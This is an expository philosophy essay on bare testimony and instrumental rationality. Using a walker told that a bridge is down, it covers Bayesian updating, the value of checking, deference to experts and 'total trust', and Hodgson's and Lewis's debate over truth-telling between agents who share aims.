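# Whether bare testimony gives instrumentally rational agents reasons to act

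## What is bare testimony, and what counts as a reason for an instrumentally rational agent?

In philosophy, testimony is any assertion one person makes to another, not just one made in court. People learned most of what they know about history, science, geography and one another this way. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady points out that many people have never seen a baby born, and most have never examined the circulation of the blood. Work on testimony has mostly dealt with when a hearer may believe what a speaker says. A more practical question is whether someone's word alone can make it rational for an agent to act differently, if the agent cares only about achieving its aims.

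Suppose a walker is about to take a short path home that crosses a river by a footbridge. The other way home is a long detour by road. A stranger coming towards her says that the bridge is down, and walks on. She does not expect to see him again. The river is out of sight, and going to look would use up the time that the short path saves. Should she turn back and take the road?

The stranger's remark did not change the condition of the bridge, and he gave the walker no grounds for it. The remark is bare testimony, which is an assertion that the hearer has not checked and that comes with no argument, proof or enforceable guarantee. The walker would have had more than his word if he had shown her a photograph of broken planks, or if she had gone down to the river and looked. A penalty for lying would also matter, because a park warden who could lose his job over a false report has a motive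 for accuracy that a passing stranger lacks.

It is less obvious that bare testimony should exclude argument. Suppose the stranger adds that last night's flood carried off the supports. The walker cannot check this either, so she now has two unchecked assertions, which support each other at most by fitting together. An argument gives her more than the speaker's word only if she can assess some of it herself, as a reader can check the steps of a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician.

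An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a more minimal case, the "null setting", in which the hearer has no second witness, no sign that the speaker is an expert or has a professional duty to be accurate, and no special knowledge about the speaker at all. Asking a stranger for directions comes close, though one soon notices whether the stranger is local. Bare testimony is a wider category. A friend of twenty years who tells a walker that the bridge is down, and offers nothing in support, is also giving bare testimony. The walker may draw on everything she knows about the friend, but she has no check on this particular assertion.

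### An agent with aims and no other reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) opens by defining someone as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a person who decides to give up smoking, for whom it would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps to quit.

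Almost everyone accepts that rationality includes taking the means to one's ends. Instrumentalism is the stronger view that all reasons for action are means-end reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* reports Candace Vogler's assessment that this is the default view in contemporary philosophy, but that critics have refuted it many times. In the strict sense used here, an instrumentally rational agent chooses whatever it expects to serve its aims best and recognises no other kind of reason to act. An instrumental reason is the fact, or the prospect, that an action would help to bring about something the agent wants.

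The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a principle that only passes reasons from ends to means gives nobody a reason to act unless there is already a reason to pursue some end. Instrumentalists usually appeal to desire here, so that an agent has reason to do whatever best satisfies its strongest desires taken together. This implies that a madman who wants a nuclear war more than anything else has reason to start one. Many philosophers find that intolerable, and it is a serious objection to instrumentalism as a complete theory of practical reason. It matters less for the question about testimony, where the agent's narrowness is useful. Such an agent will not take the stranger's word out of politeness or to avoid insulting him, so his word gives it a reason only if it bears on something the agent wants.

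An instrumentally rational agent need not be selfish. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness, and an instrumentalist can agree, provided that sparing the stranger is what one most wants. (It is doubtful that Hume was an instrumentalist himself. On one reading, he thought that actions can be neither in accordance with reason nor contrary to it.) Shaver (2011), in *The instrumental theory*, makes the general point that if people do not always pursue their own interest, an instrumental account allows that they can act rationally against it. The walker's reasoning about the bridge has the same form whether she is hurrying home for her supper or carrying medicine to a neighbour.

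### From belief to action

The stranger's remark directly gives the walker at most a reason to believe something. This reason is evidential, meaning that an observation, here the fact that he said it, makes a proposition more probable. It is not yet a reason to act, because another walker with no plan to cross the river could believe the remark just as firmly and carry on as before. For the walker going home, the belief is about means. She wants to get home, she thought the short path would take her there, and now she has some reason to think that it will not.

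Someone who has an aim and a belief about how to achieve it can be irrational for failing to act on them. The philosopher John Broome imagines a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that the window is the only way out. The man intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He is irrational even though his beliefs are in order. A walker who fully believed the stranger and still wanted to be home quickly, but kept walking towards the river, would be making a milder version of the same mistake.

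But suppose the stranger was lying and the bridge is sound. Whether the walker had a reason to take the road depends on how we use the word "reason", and philosophers disagree about that. In a stock example, a woman wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. She has a reason to pour it if reasons depend on how things look to her, but not if they depend on how things are. Gibbons raises the same puzzle by asking whether someone who wants milk, and wrongly thinks there is some at home, has any reason to go to the store. An account of testimony can leave this verbal question open, because agents have to decide on the evidence they have. What matters is whether the stranger's word makes the detour the sensible choice on the walker's evidence, and it can do that even when it is false.

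She does not have to be certain, either. An action will often only probably achieve an end, and the strength of the reason to take it can vary with that probability. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, but he is very unlikely to write the review even if he accepts the commission, so he arguably has less reason to accept than a prompt colleague would. An agent can also act on a claim she does not believe. A driver in a hurry may follow a stranger's complicated directions while doubting them, and an observer could not tell her from a driver who believed them. Similarly, the walker might think the bridge is probably fine and still take the road, if a wasted trip to the river would be bad enough for her.

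### Three ways to give someone a reason

Enoch's *Reason-Giving and the Law* (2011) distinguishes three kinds of reason-giving. In one, which Enoch calls purely epistemic, a person gives someone a reason only by drawing their attention to one they already had. For example, a man is about to tell a colleague what he thinks of him, and a friend points out that the scene would sour the atmosphere in the department. The man already had that reason to keep quiet, and the friend made him notice it.

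A grocer who raises the price of milk gives her customers a reason to buy less of it by changing the facts. This is triggering, since the customers already had a reason to save money and the new price makes it apply to milk. Requests seem to work differently. When Enoch asks someone with no interest in his topic to read a mediocre draft, that person seems to gain a reason to read it because he asked. Enoch calls it robust reason-giving when the request itself creates the reason, rather than only revealing or triggering one.

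The stranger's remark fits most naturally under the epistemic heading, because if the bridge is down, the walker already had a reason to take the road and did not know it. Someone who thinks that reasons depend on evidence might instead call the remark triggering, since it adds to her evidence and so activates a standing reason to avoid routes that are probably blocked. An instrumentalist can accept either description. On both, the remark leaves the walker's aims unchanged and works as a fallen signpost or a price label does, by bearing on how she can get what she wants.

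Robust reason-giving is harder for an instrumentalist to accept. A suggestion that Enoch credits to the legal philosopher John Gardner helps to show why. An agent's reasoning can be modelled as a practical syllogism, with a general premise about what to pursue, a particular premise about the circumstances, and an action as the conclusion. The walker's general premise is that she should get home quickly, and her particular premise is about which routes are open. A person who points out a reason shows the agent a syllogism that was already available, and a person who triggers a reason changes the particular premise. A speaker would have to supply a new general premise to create a reason from nothing.

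For an instrumentalist, the general premises are the agent's own aims, and nobody can add to them just by asking. Persuasion can give a person a new aim, but her old aims supplied no reason for it. If the reader of Enoch's draft likes to please him or hopes for a favour in return, his request triggered a reason she already had. Otherwise she has no reason to read it. Enoch himself treats requests as a special case of triggering, though other philosophers dispute his analysis.

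### Evidence, incentives and trust

There are three main answers to the question about the walker. The simplest is that testimony is evidence like any other. Wet pavements are a sign of rain because pavements are wet more often when it has rained, and a stranger's report of a broken bridge is a sign of a broken bridge if people make such reports more often when they are true. Alvin Goldman and others have developed this answer in Bayesian terms, which describe how to revise probabilities in light of new observations.

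Unlike a wet pavement, however, a speaker chooses what to convey. This suggests an answer familiar from game theory, that a speaker's word gives a reason only where the speaker has an incentive to be truthful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out Paul Faulkner's argument, which compares conversation to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. On his account, the hearer wants the truth, while the speaker wants to be believed whether or not what he says is true. Mona Simion replies that a speaker who wants to be believed may also want to tell the truth. Faulkner's argument needs speakers who want *only* to be believed, and she doubts that all speakers are like that. The stranger on the path has no obvious use for the walker's detour, but it is no easier to say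 what he gains by telling her the truth. The answer from incentives is compatible with the answer from evidence, because a speaker's incentives affect how good his word is as evidence.

The answer from trust does compete with it. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, argues that a speaker who tells someone something offers them a reason to believe it that comes from the invitation to trust, not from evidence. *Getting Told and Being Believed* similarly argues that this reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Such a reason would be the counterpart, for belief, of robust reason-giving, and an instrumentally rational agent has the same motive to be suspicious of it, since the agent can ask what accepting the invitation would do for its aims.

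Epistemologists have a related dispute over whether testimony needs independent support. Reductionists, following Hume, say that it does. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, describes them as requiring the hearer to have positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the speaker's report reliable. Global reductionists look for reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, but checking one person's word usually means relying on another's. Local reductionists look only for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. Their critics answer that a three-year-old has no such reasons for believing her parents, and that a traveller in a new country seems entitled to believe the first person who tells him where his hotel is. Anti-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, conclude that a hearer may accept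 testimony unless something counts against it. The standard objection is that this permits gullibility, since a reader may know nothing against an anonymous blogger and still be foolish to believe him. Jennifer Lackey and others defend hybrid views, on which the hearer needs some positive reasons, though weaker ones than reductionists demand, and the speaker must in fact be reliable.

The walker has some grounds that a local reductionist could use, such as the fact that people out walking rarely invent broken bridges. An anti-reductionist would let her believe the stranger without them. But being permitted to believe the stranger does not settle what an instrumentally rational agent should do, because such an agent also has to decide how much to risk on the belief. It might still accept strangers' word by default, since looking for grounds takes effort and the default usually works. The Stanford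 Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if strangers' reports were largely untrue, people who acted on them would mostly fail and would presumably become less willing to accept them. An agent that keeps the default because it usually works is relying on past results, which are roughly the kind of independent support that reductionists ask for.

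## How can someone's word make it rational to act differently?

If the stranger's remark is only evidence about means, whether the walker should turn back depends on how much the remark raises the probability that the bridge is down, and on what she stands to gain or lose.

Suppose the short path is worth 10 to her if the bridge stands. If the bridge is down, she will reach the river at dusk and have to come back, which is worth −20. The road is worth 4 either way. If p is the probability that the bridge is down, the expected value of the short path is 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. Before she meets anyone, she puts p at 0.1, which gives the path an expected value of 7, so she is right to set out along it. The two routes are equally good when p is 0.2, and above that she should take the road.

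### How strong the remark must be

Bayes' rule for revising probabilities is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule is then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more likely the speaker is to say this if it is true than if it is false. The walker starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the bridge is broken, and the switching point of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Reaching the switching point takes a likelihood ratio of 9/4, or 2.25, and she stays on the path if the ratio is lower.

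Suppose two strangers would each say "the bridge is down" with probability 0.8 if it were down. One is careful and would say this with a probability of only 0.05 if the bridge were sound. His likelihood ratio is 16, which raises her odds that the bridge is down to 16 to 9, a probability of 0.64. The short path is then worth −9.2, so she should take the road. The other is an alarmist who would say this with probability 0.4 even if the bridge were sound. His likelihood ratio is 2, which raises her probability only to about 0.18. The short path is then worth about 4.5, still slightly more than the road, so she should keep going.

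Both men report a broken bridge four times out of five, but they differ in how often they raise a false alarm, so the walker needs to know both rates. A warning can be good evidence even if strangers seldom speak. If a stranger would speak up with probability 0.08 when the bridge is down and 0.005 when it is not, the ratio is still 16, and his warning is as good as the careful man's.

The alarmist's remark is evidence too. It nearly doubles the probability that the bridge is down and cuts the short path's lead over the road from 3 points to about half a point. Someone who counts anything in favour of an action as a reason for it could say that the alarmist gave the walker a reason to take the road, though one too weak to change her choice. Whether testimony changes what it is rational to do depends on the hearer's stakes as well as on the speaker. If the walker would lose 80 points instead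 of 20 on a wasted trip, the road would have been the better choice before anyone spoke, and only word that the bridge was *sound* could have changed her route.

At the original stakes, a remark with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise her probability only to about 0.31. She would still think the stranger was probably wrong, but the short path would be worth less than 1, so she should take the road.

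### Whether to check first

Suppose the walker could climb a hill beside the path and see whether the bridge is broken. If she doesn't climb, she takes the road after the careful stranger's warning and gets 4. If she climbs, she has a 0.64 chance of seeing a broken bridge and taking the road, and a 0.36 chance of seeing a sound one and getting 10. Before counting the time and effort, climbing gives her an average of 6.16, a gain of 2.16. If the time and effort of climbing outweigh that gain, it is rational to act on his word without checking.

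| | Probability that the bridge is down | Value of the short path | Better route | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 0.10 | 7.0 | short path | 2.40 |
| After the careful stranger's warning | 0.64 | −9.2 | road | 2.16 |
| After the alarmist's warning | 0.18 | 4.5 | short path | 4.36 |

The weaker warning makes a check more valuable because a check is worth most to someone who is nearly undecided. The alarmist leaves the walker close to the switching point, where the value of a check peaks at 4.8. If climbing to check lowers her payoff by 3, she should climb after the alarmist's warning, but not after the careful stranger's or before she meets anyone. So a remark too weak to change her choice between the two routes can still change what she does, if she is able to check. If the climb would use up all the time that the short path saves, it lowers her payoff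 by 6, which is more than a check is ever worth.

She can also work out in advance how much meeting each man is worth. If the careful stranger warns with the probabilities given above, his silence also tells her something, lowering her probability to about 0.02. Averaging over his warning and his silence, she can expect 8.65 if she is going to meet him, against 7 if she meets nobody. Meeting the alarmist is worth nothing to a walker who cannot check, since neither his warning nor his silence would change her route.

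As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967, showing that a coherent agent will collect free evidence and not ignore it. Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931. The guarantee covers only the agent's own expectations, so a walker who is badly wrong about how often strangers raise false alarms can end up worse off for listening to them.

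### Hume and the supply of experience

Hume's classic answer, in *Of Miracles*, is that the walker learns the likelihood ratio, at least roughly, from experience. He sees no connection between testimony and fact that anyone could know in advance. In his view, people rely on witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and that most people have tolerable memories, lean towards the truth and feel shame when caught lying. Hume adds that experience also teaches people to be wary when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence.

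One of his examples is gossip about marriages. In country places, he writes, two young people of equal condition cannot see each other twice without the whole neighbourhood pairing them off. People enjoy spreading such news, and a sensible person ignores it until better evidence arrives. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because the neighbours would say the same thing whether or not there was a match. (A speaker who picks his words for their effect on the hearer makes the ratio harder to estimate, since it then depends on what he wants her to do.)

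Hume's rule for miracles also has a Bayesian reading. When someone tells him that a dead man has come back to life, he asks whether it is more probable that the speaker is deceiving or deceived, or that the event really happened. The walker can ask the same about the bridge. The probability that the bridge is down and the careful stranger says so is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. The probability that it stands and he says so anyway is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. The report is therefore more probably true than false, and dividing 0.08 by the total of 0.125 gives 0.64 again. If the initial probability that the bridge was down had been one in a million, the same report would have raised it only to about sixteen in a million.

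Judging testimony by past experience can lead a reasonable person to reject a truth. Hume says that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost "reasoned justly", since nothing in the prince's experience resembled it.

The best-known objection, which comes from Coady, is that nobody has enough experience of the right kind. *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony* (O'Brien 2020) notes that Coady reads Hume as a global reductionist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to find out first-hand whether testimony about history, medicine or biology is reliable, a person would have to confirm a great many facts in those fields, and almost nobody has the time or the means. Coady adds that people do not seem to weigh probabilities at all in ordinary cases. When he rings the telephone company about a lost bill, an anonymous voice tells him that he owes $165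 by 15 June, and it never occurs to him to ask whether the speaker is honest.

The second point is weaker than the first. As Stephen Schiffer replied, a belief can rest on something the believer isn't thinking about at the time. Coady would presumably have become suspicious if the voice had asked for $165,000.

The shortage of first-hand checks is more serious, but it can be eased in several ways. Elizabeth Fricker argued that testimony is too mixed a category to have one level of reliability. People are very reliable about which music they like and less so about politics, so a hearer can judge the reliability of a narrow class of reports without first settling how reliable testimony is as a whole. The older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that hearers bring background knowledge to any conversation, such as that people seldom lie without a motive and that known liars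 lose the trust of others. Hearers also test many reports by acting on them, as when a driver follows a stranger's directions to a petrol station.

That last source of evidence suits an instrumentally rational agent particularly well, because the checks require nothing beyond what the agent was going to do anyway. But they work better for directions than for warnings. A driver who follows directions learns whether they were right, while a walker who takes the road because of a warning that the bridge is down never finds out whether it was. People discover that a warning was false mainly when someone ignores it, so a cautious person may have very little evidence of how often warnings are false, which is the figure that matters most.

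Still, acting on testimony can require much less than Coady's objection supposes. Suppose the walker knows only that the man in front of her is either the careful stranger or the alarmist. If she thinks the two equally likely, his average chance of raising a false alarm is 0.225, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.6 and she should take the road. She should take it as long as she thinks there is at least a 13 per cent chance that he is the careful one. A decision like hers requires only a rough idea of what people are like. Hume's demand still applies, since even a rough figure needs some basis, but it becomes much easier to meet.

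### Experts who doubt themselves

So far the speaker has made a flat assertion and the walker has done the arithmetic, but advisers often do some of it for her. A park ranger might say there is a 90 per cent chance the bridge is standing. If the walker regards the ranger as an expert, the obvious response is to adopt that figure. Philosophers call this rule Reflection, which says that one should adopt an expert's probabilities on the supposition that the expert holds them.

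Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, start from a case in which Reflection fails. Some experts are modest, meaning that they are not certain that their own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Suppose the walker wants to rely on whichever of two rangers is better informed, and one of them, Ruth, is 70 per cent sure that she is the better informed one. On the supposition that Ruth is better informed, the walker must be certain that she is. But Reflection requires the walker, on that same supposition, to adopt all of Ruth's opinions, including the 70 per cent. The walker cannot do both. Nothing is wrong with Ruth's judgement, and it would be strange if a little self-doubt made it impossible to defer to her.

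The usual repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. This removes the contradiction but still permits deference to some terrible experts. Suppose there are two possibilities, which the walker thinks equally likely, and the expert always gives a probability of 0.8 to the false one. The walker satisfies New Reflection, because if the expert learned that she was the expert, she could work out which possibility was actual. But as the walker also knows, the expert as things stand would take the wrong side of any even bet between the two, so nobody should defer to her.

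Dorst and colleagues define deference in terms of decisions. A hearer defers to an expert if, whatever choice she faces, she expects to do at least as well by using the expert's probabilities as by using her own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. An instrumentally rational agent can accept this definition as it stands, because it depends only on how well the agent expects to do.

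### Total trust

The bridge version of a worked example from *Deference Done Better* shows how a hearer can defer in this sense without copying. After heavy rain, the walker thinks the bridge is equally likely to be standing or down. If it is standing, the ranger is 0.9 confident that it is standing. If it is down, she is 0.8 confident that it is down. The ranger is modest because in each case she gives some probability to the other possibility, in which the expert opinion is different from hers.

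If the walker learned that the ranger gave 0.9 to the bridge standing, she would know that it was standing rather than adopt 0.9 herself, since the ranger gives that figure in no other case. Suppose instead that she must decide, before hearing any figure, whether to base her route on the ranger's probabilities. On her own she would take the road, which is worth 4. If the bridge is standing, the ranger gives 0.1 to its being down, so she would take the short path, which is then worth 10. If the bridge is down, the ranger gives 0.8 to its being down, so she would take the road, which is worth 4. On average, she can expect 7 by relying on the ranger.

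The same holds for any other stakes, because the ranger is closer to the truth than the walker in both cases. Whenever the walker's even odds would lead her to the right choice, the ranger's odds would too. But sometimes the ranger's caution means that the walker gains nothing by handing the decision over. If a wasted trip meant a loss of 80, the ranger's remaining 10 per cent of doubt would be enough for him to choose the road even when the bridge was sound, and the walker would get 4, just as she would on her own. She would do better, getting 7 on average, if she could hear the ranger's figure first and draw her own conclusion from it. So she may be willing to hand the decision over even when that is not the best use of the expert.

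The condition that makes this work is total trust. Call the average value that someone expects a quantity to have, weighted by their probabilities, their estimate of it. A hearer totally trusts an expert if, for every quantity X and every threshold t:

hearer's estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, ≥ t

Total trust requires that when the hearer learns that the expert's estimate is at least some value, her own estimate becomes at least that value too. The rule for low estimates follows, since a low estimate of X is a high estimate of minus X. Total trust is weaker than Reflection, which requires the hearer's estimate to match the expert's exactly. The walker meets the condition for total trust, because her probability that the bridge stands becomes 1 when she learns that the ranger's is at least 0.9.

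The hearer has to trust the expert about every quantity, not just about the probability of every proposition. Dorst had earlier conjectured that trust about propositions was enough, if it included conditional probabilities, but Husic and Fitelson found a counterexample by computer. In it, the hearer gives three possibilities probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and she trusts the expert about each proposition. She is offered a bet that pays 29 in the first case and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert would accept it whichever possibility is actual, but the hearer expects to lose 0.26 by it, so she would not hand this decision over. A choice depends on how much is at stake in each possibility as well as on how probable each one is, and trust about propositions alone does not cover every combination of the two.

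### Why trust, better decisions and accuracy go together

The main theorem in *Deference Done Better* is that a hearer totally trusts an expert exactly when she would rather use the expert's probabilities than her own for every decision. To see why this preference requires total trust, suppose that trust fails for some quantity, and the hearer expects it to be only 90 in cases where the expert's estimate is at least 100. She can choose between a payment equal to that quantity and a fixed payment just under 100. If she used the expert's probabilities, she would choose the uncertain payment in all those cases. But she expects it to bring only 90 in them, so she would rather take the fixed payment.

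The other half is nearly as simple with only two options. The expert's probabilities favour the first option when her estimate of its advantage over the second is zero or more. If the hearer totally trusts her and learns this, the hearer also expects the first option to do at least as well as the second. The same reasoning applies when the expert favours the second option, so the hearer never expects to regret the expert's choice. With three or more options, the expert's choice reveals several comparisons at once, and the proof takes more work.

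Dorst and colleagues also describe when this kind of trust is possible. In each possibility, the expert's opinions must be an average of what she would think if she knew she was the expert and what the expert would think in the other possibilities she leaves open. The hearer's own probabilities must be an average of the opinions the hearer thinks the expert might have. The ranger gives either 0.9 or 0.2 to the bridge standing, so any walker whose own probability is from 0.2 to 0.9 can totally trust her. The walker from the original story, who gave it 0.9, just qualifies. A walker who had crossed the bridge ten minutes earlier and was 99 per cent sure it was standing would not, because there are bets that the ranger would always accept and that this walker would expect to lose.

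A second theorem is that a hearer totally trusts an expert about some quantity exactly when she expects the expert's estimate of it to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable here if it is strictly proper, meaning that people expect to score best by reporting their actual estimate. Squared error is one such measure. In the two-possibility case, the ranger's squared error is 0.01 or 0.04, while the walker's is 0.25 either way.

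It matters that the theorem covers every such measure, because an expert can do better on one of them and still be a worse guide to action. Suppose the original walker, who gives 0.1 to the bridge being down, meets a nervous ranger whose probability for this is 1 if the bridge is down and 0.3 if it is standing. The walker expects the ranger to do slightly better than she does on squared error, 0.081 against 0.09. But both of the ranger's figures are above 0.2, so a walker who adopted them would always go round by the road, for a value of 4 instead of 7. Squared error is sensitive to differences in probability across the whole scale, while the walker's decision depends only on which side of 0.2 a probability falls. An expert worth trusting with every decision has to do well at every such dividing line.

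Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, links accuracy to decisions more directly. He uses a measure due to Jason Konek that scores a set of probabilities by the gambles it would lead someone to accept or refuse. Inaccuracy on this measure is the amount the person would lose by accepting losing gambles plus the amount they would forgo by refusing winning ones. Using this measure shortens Molinari's proof of the equivalence.

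Total trust is a very demanding condition, however, because it covers every possible decision, and a hearer usually has a more limited set in mind. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) adapts Konek's measure to someone who must decide whether to delegate to an agent before knowing exactly which choices will come up. That person compares the average loss she expects from the agent's decisions with the average loss she expects from her own, giving more weight to the kinds of gamble that are more likely to arise. By this standard, the nervous ranger might be a good adviser for a walker who faces many different decisions, even though the ranger is a bad adviser for the trip home.

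### Trust about some questions only

Few experts deserve trust about everything. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, to whom we defer about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. To cover such cases, they define local deference as total trust restricted to quantities that depend only on the answer to a particular question. In the walker's case, the question is whether the bridge is down.

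Once trust is local, someone can trust an expert without copying her probabilities, even when the expert has no self-doubt. Suppose that a ranger gives a probability of 1, 0.6 or 0 to the bridge being down. She is always right at the extremes, but when she gives 0.6 the bridge is down only half the time. She gives 0.6 half the time and each extreme a quarter of the time, so a walker who has not yet heard her gives 0.5 to the bridge being down. On hearing "0.6", the walker should stay at 0.5 rather than copy the ranger. Before hearing her, though, the walker should still prefer the ranger's probabilities for any bet on the bridge. For instance, the walker would turn down a ticket that costs 0.55 and pays 1 if the bridge is down. The ranger would buy it whenever she gave 0.6 or 1, and the walker can expect to gain about 0.09 by letting her decide, because her knowledge at the extremes gains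 more than her mistakes at 0.6 lose.

The accuracy theorem holds for one quantity at a time, so it applies to local experts without change. For decisions, Dorst and colleagues prove that a hearer who would let an expert make every decision about a question must totally trust the expert about it, but they only conjecture the converse.

Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* uses "local" in a different sense. Deferring locally means matching the expert's probability for a single claim after learning it, and deferring globally means matching all of the expert's probabilities after learning all of them. The distinction matters for testimony because a speaker normally tells the hearer one probability and not her whole set of opinions. The two kinds of deference can differ, as in an example from the logician Haim Gaifman. Three possibilities are arranged in a circle, and in each one the expert splits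 her probability equally between that possibility and the next. A hearer who thinks all three equally likely can match any single probability from this expert, but not the whole set. Gallow proves that the two norms differ only for experts with this circular pattern, and that adding an independent coin toss is enough to remove the pattern. A hearer who wants to match an expert's opinions therefore loses almost nothing by hearing them one at a time.

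### Whose aims the expert serves

All of these results assume that the hearer combines the expert's probabilities with the hearer's own payoffs. The ranger supplies her estimate of how likely the bridge is to be standing, and the walker's payoffs of 10, −20 and 4 then determine which choice is best. The term "power of attorney" fits only if the attorney wants what the client wants.

Suppose instead that the ranger chooses the route herself and is responsible for the cost of any rescue. She might send everyone by the road even when she is 90 per cent sure that the bridge is sound. The walker from the rainy day would then get 4 instead of an average of 7, although the ranger's probabilities were no less accurate. Letting the walker choose does not remove the problem, because the theorems concern the ranger's actual probabilities, and the walker hears only the ones she announces. A ranger who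 wants the path empty can announce that the bridge is probably down.

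## Would instrumentally rational agents with the same aims tell each other the truth?

D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that perfectly rational agents who share an aim, and know that they share it, have no reason to tell each other the truth or to believe each other. This conflicts with how the case of the ranger and the walker seems. A ranger who wants the path empty has a motive to mislead the walker. If she wanted exactly what the walker wants, she would have no such motive, and it seems obvious that she would tell the truth and that the walker could rely on it.

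Hodgson's agents are act-utilitarians, who hold that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent. An act-utilitarian is therefore an instrumentally rational agent whose only aim is that things go as well as possible overall. Hodgson wanted to show that a society of act-utilitarians would do worse than one that followed ordinary moral rules. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* points out that even if he was right, act-utilitarianism might still be true, and people would merely have a reason not to live by it. But his argument about truth-telling applies to any two agents who want the same outcomes to the same degree, whether or not their aim is a moral one.

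### Hodgson's circle

Suppose the stranger on the path knows whether the bridge is standing and wants only what the walker wants, which is for her to get home by the better route. Both are perfectly rational. Each knows all this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Applied to these two, Hodgson's argument is roughly this:

1. The stranger will tell the truth only if he thinks it will have better results than saying something else.
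2. His words have results only through what the walker does on hearing them, so the truth has better results only if she expects him to tell it.
3. She will expect the truth only if she thinks he has a reason to tell it.
4. But he has a reason to tell it only if he thinks she expects it.
5. So her expectation has to rest on his belief about what she expects, and his belief has to rest on her already expecting it. Neither can come first.

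Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, reduces the circle to two conditionals. If telling the truth is the most useful act, the hearer expects it, and if the hearer expects it, it is the most useful act. Both conditionals can be true when the hearer doesn't expect the truth and telling it is of no use. Hodgson argued the same way about promises. Two act-utilitarians who have agreed to play tennis will each go to the courts only if the other is likely to, and their agreement doesn't make either more likely to go unless each already thinks the other will act on it.

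Hodgson's point is that the stranger has nothing to gain by informing the walker unless she will take his words as information. Hodgson does not claim that the stranger has a reason to lie. A speaker with the same aims as his listener can have one, as when someone tells a friend that she looks lovely in a hat, but a lie like that works because the friend enjoys believing it. The walker cares about the bridge only as a way home. She can't expect better information to leave her worse off, and the stranger's payoffs are the same as hers, so he has nothing to gain by deceiving her if he thinks her competent to choose a route.

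### Three stable patterns

Suppose the stranger can say only "the bridge is down" or "the bridge is sound". As before, the walker thinks there is a 0.1 probability that the bridge is down. Her payoff for the short path is 10 if the bridge is sound and −20 if it is down, and her payoff for the road is 4. Each figure below is an average payoff, which is the same for both of them.

| | Walker believes what he says | Walker believes the opposite | Walker ignores him and takes the path |
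|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger tells the truth | 9.4 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Stranger says the opposite of the truth | 1.6 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Stranger speaks at random | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

If he tells the truth and she believes him, she takes the path whenever the bridge is sound and the road whenever it is down, which averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4, or 9.4. If he always says the opposite of the truth and she always believes the opposite of what he says, she makes the same choices. In either case, if only one of them changed policy, both would do worse.

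The last row shows another stable pattern, in which the stranger speaks at random and the walker ignores him. She does best to ignore random speech, and as long as she ignores him, he cannot improve matters by speaking differently. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. The pair scores 2.4 points less in it than in either of the patterns in which they communicate.

The pair therefore need to get out of babbling, which is worse for both, and to settle on either truth or systematic falsehood. Since these two have the same payoffs, the stranger can't tell from the payoffs which to choose.

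Babbling is hard to rule out, even though both parties can see that it is worse. Hodgson found the same difficulty in a simpler game, now known as Hi-Lo, in which one combination of choices is plainly the best. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, retells it with two footballers. They have an 11 per cent chance of scoring if both move right, a 10 per cent chance if both move left, and no chance if they move in different directions. Their coach tells them to go right because that gives the best chance of scoring. One player objects that going right is best for him only if his teammate goes right too, and that the coach has given his teammate no more reason to go right than he has given him.

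The player is exasperating but correct about what he can infer. He should go right if he thinks there is at least a 48 per cent chance that his teammate will, and the definition of an individually rational agent doesn't imply that the chance is that high. The coach has answered "what should we do?", but the player is asking what *he* should do, given what he expects his teammate to do.

### What else the agents may know

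David Lewis replied to Hodgson in "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness" (1972). He imagines two rational act-utilitarians in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one. Things go well only if both press the same colour. One sends the other a message about which colour to press. On Hodgson's reasoning, a message in favour of red gives the recipient no reason to press red.

According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Lewis accuses Hodgson of tacitly assuming that the utilitarians can reason only from the premises used to specify his example. But rational utilitarians can know other things too. As Piper reports the argument, they may know that they are truthful whenever it is best to give the other person true beliefs about something they know. This is consistent with their being act-utilitarians. If each knows this about the other, truth-telling has the best results, so an act-utilitarian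 will go on telling the truth.

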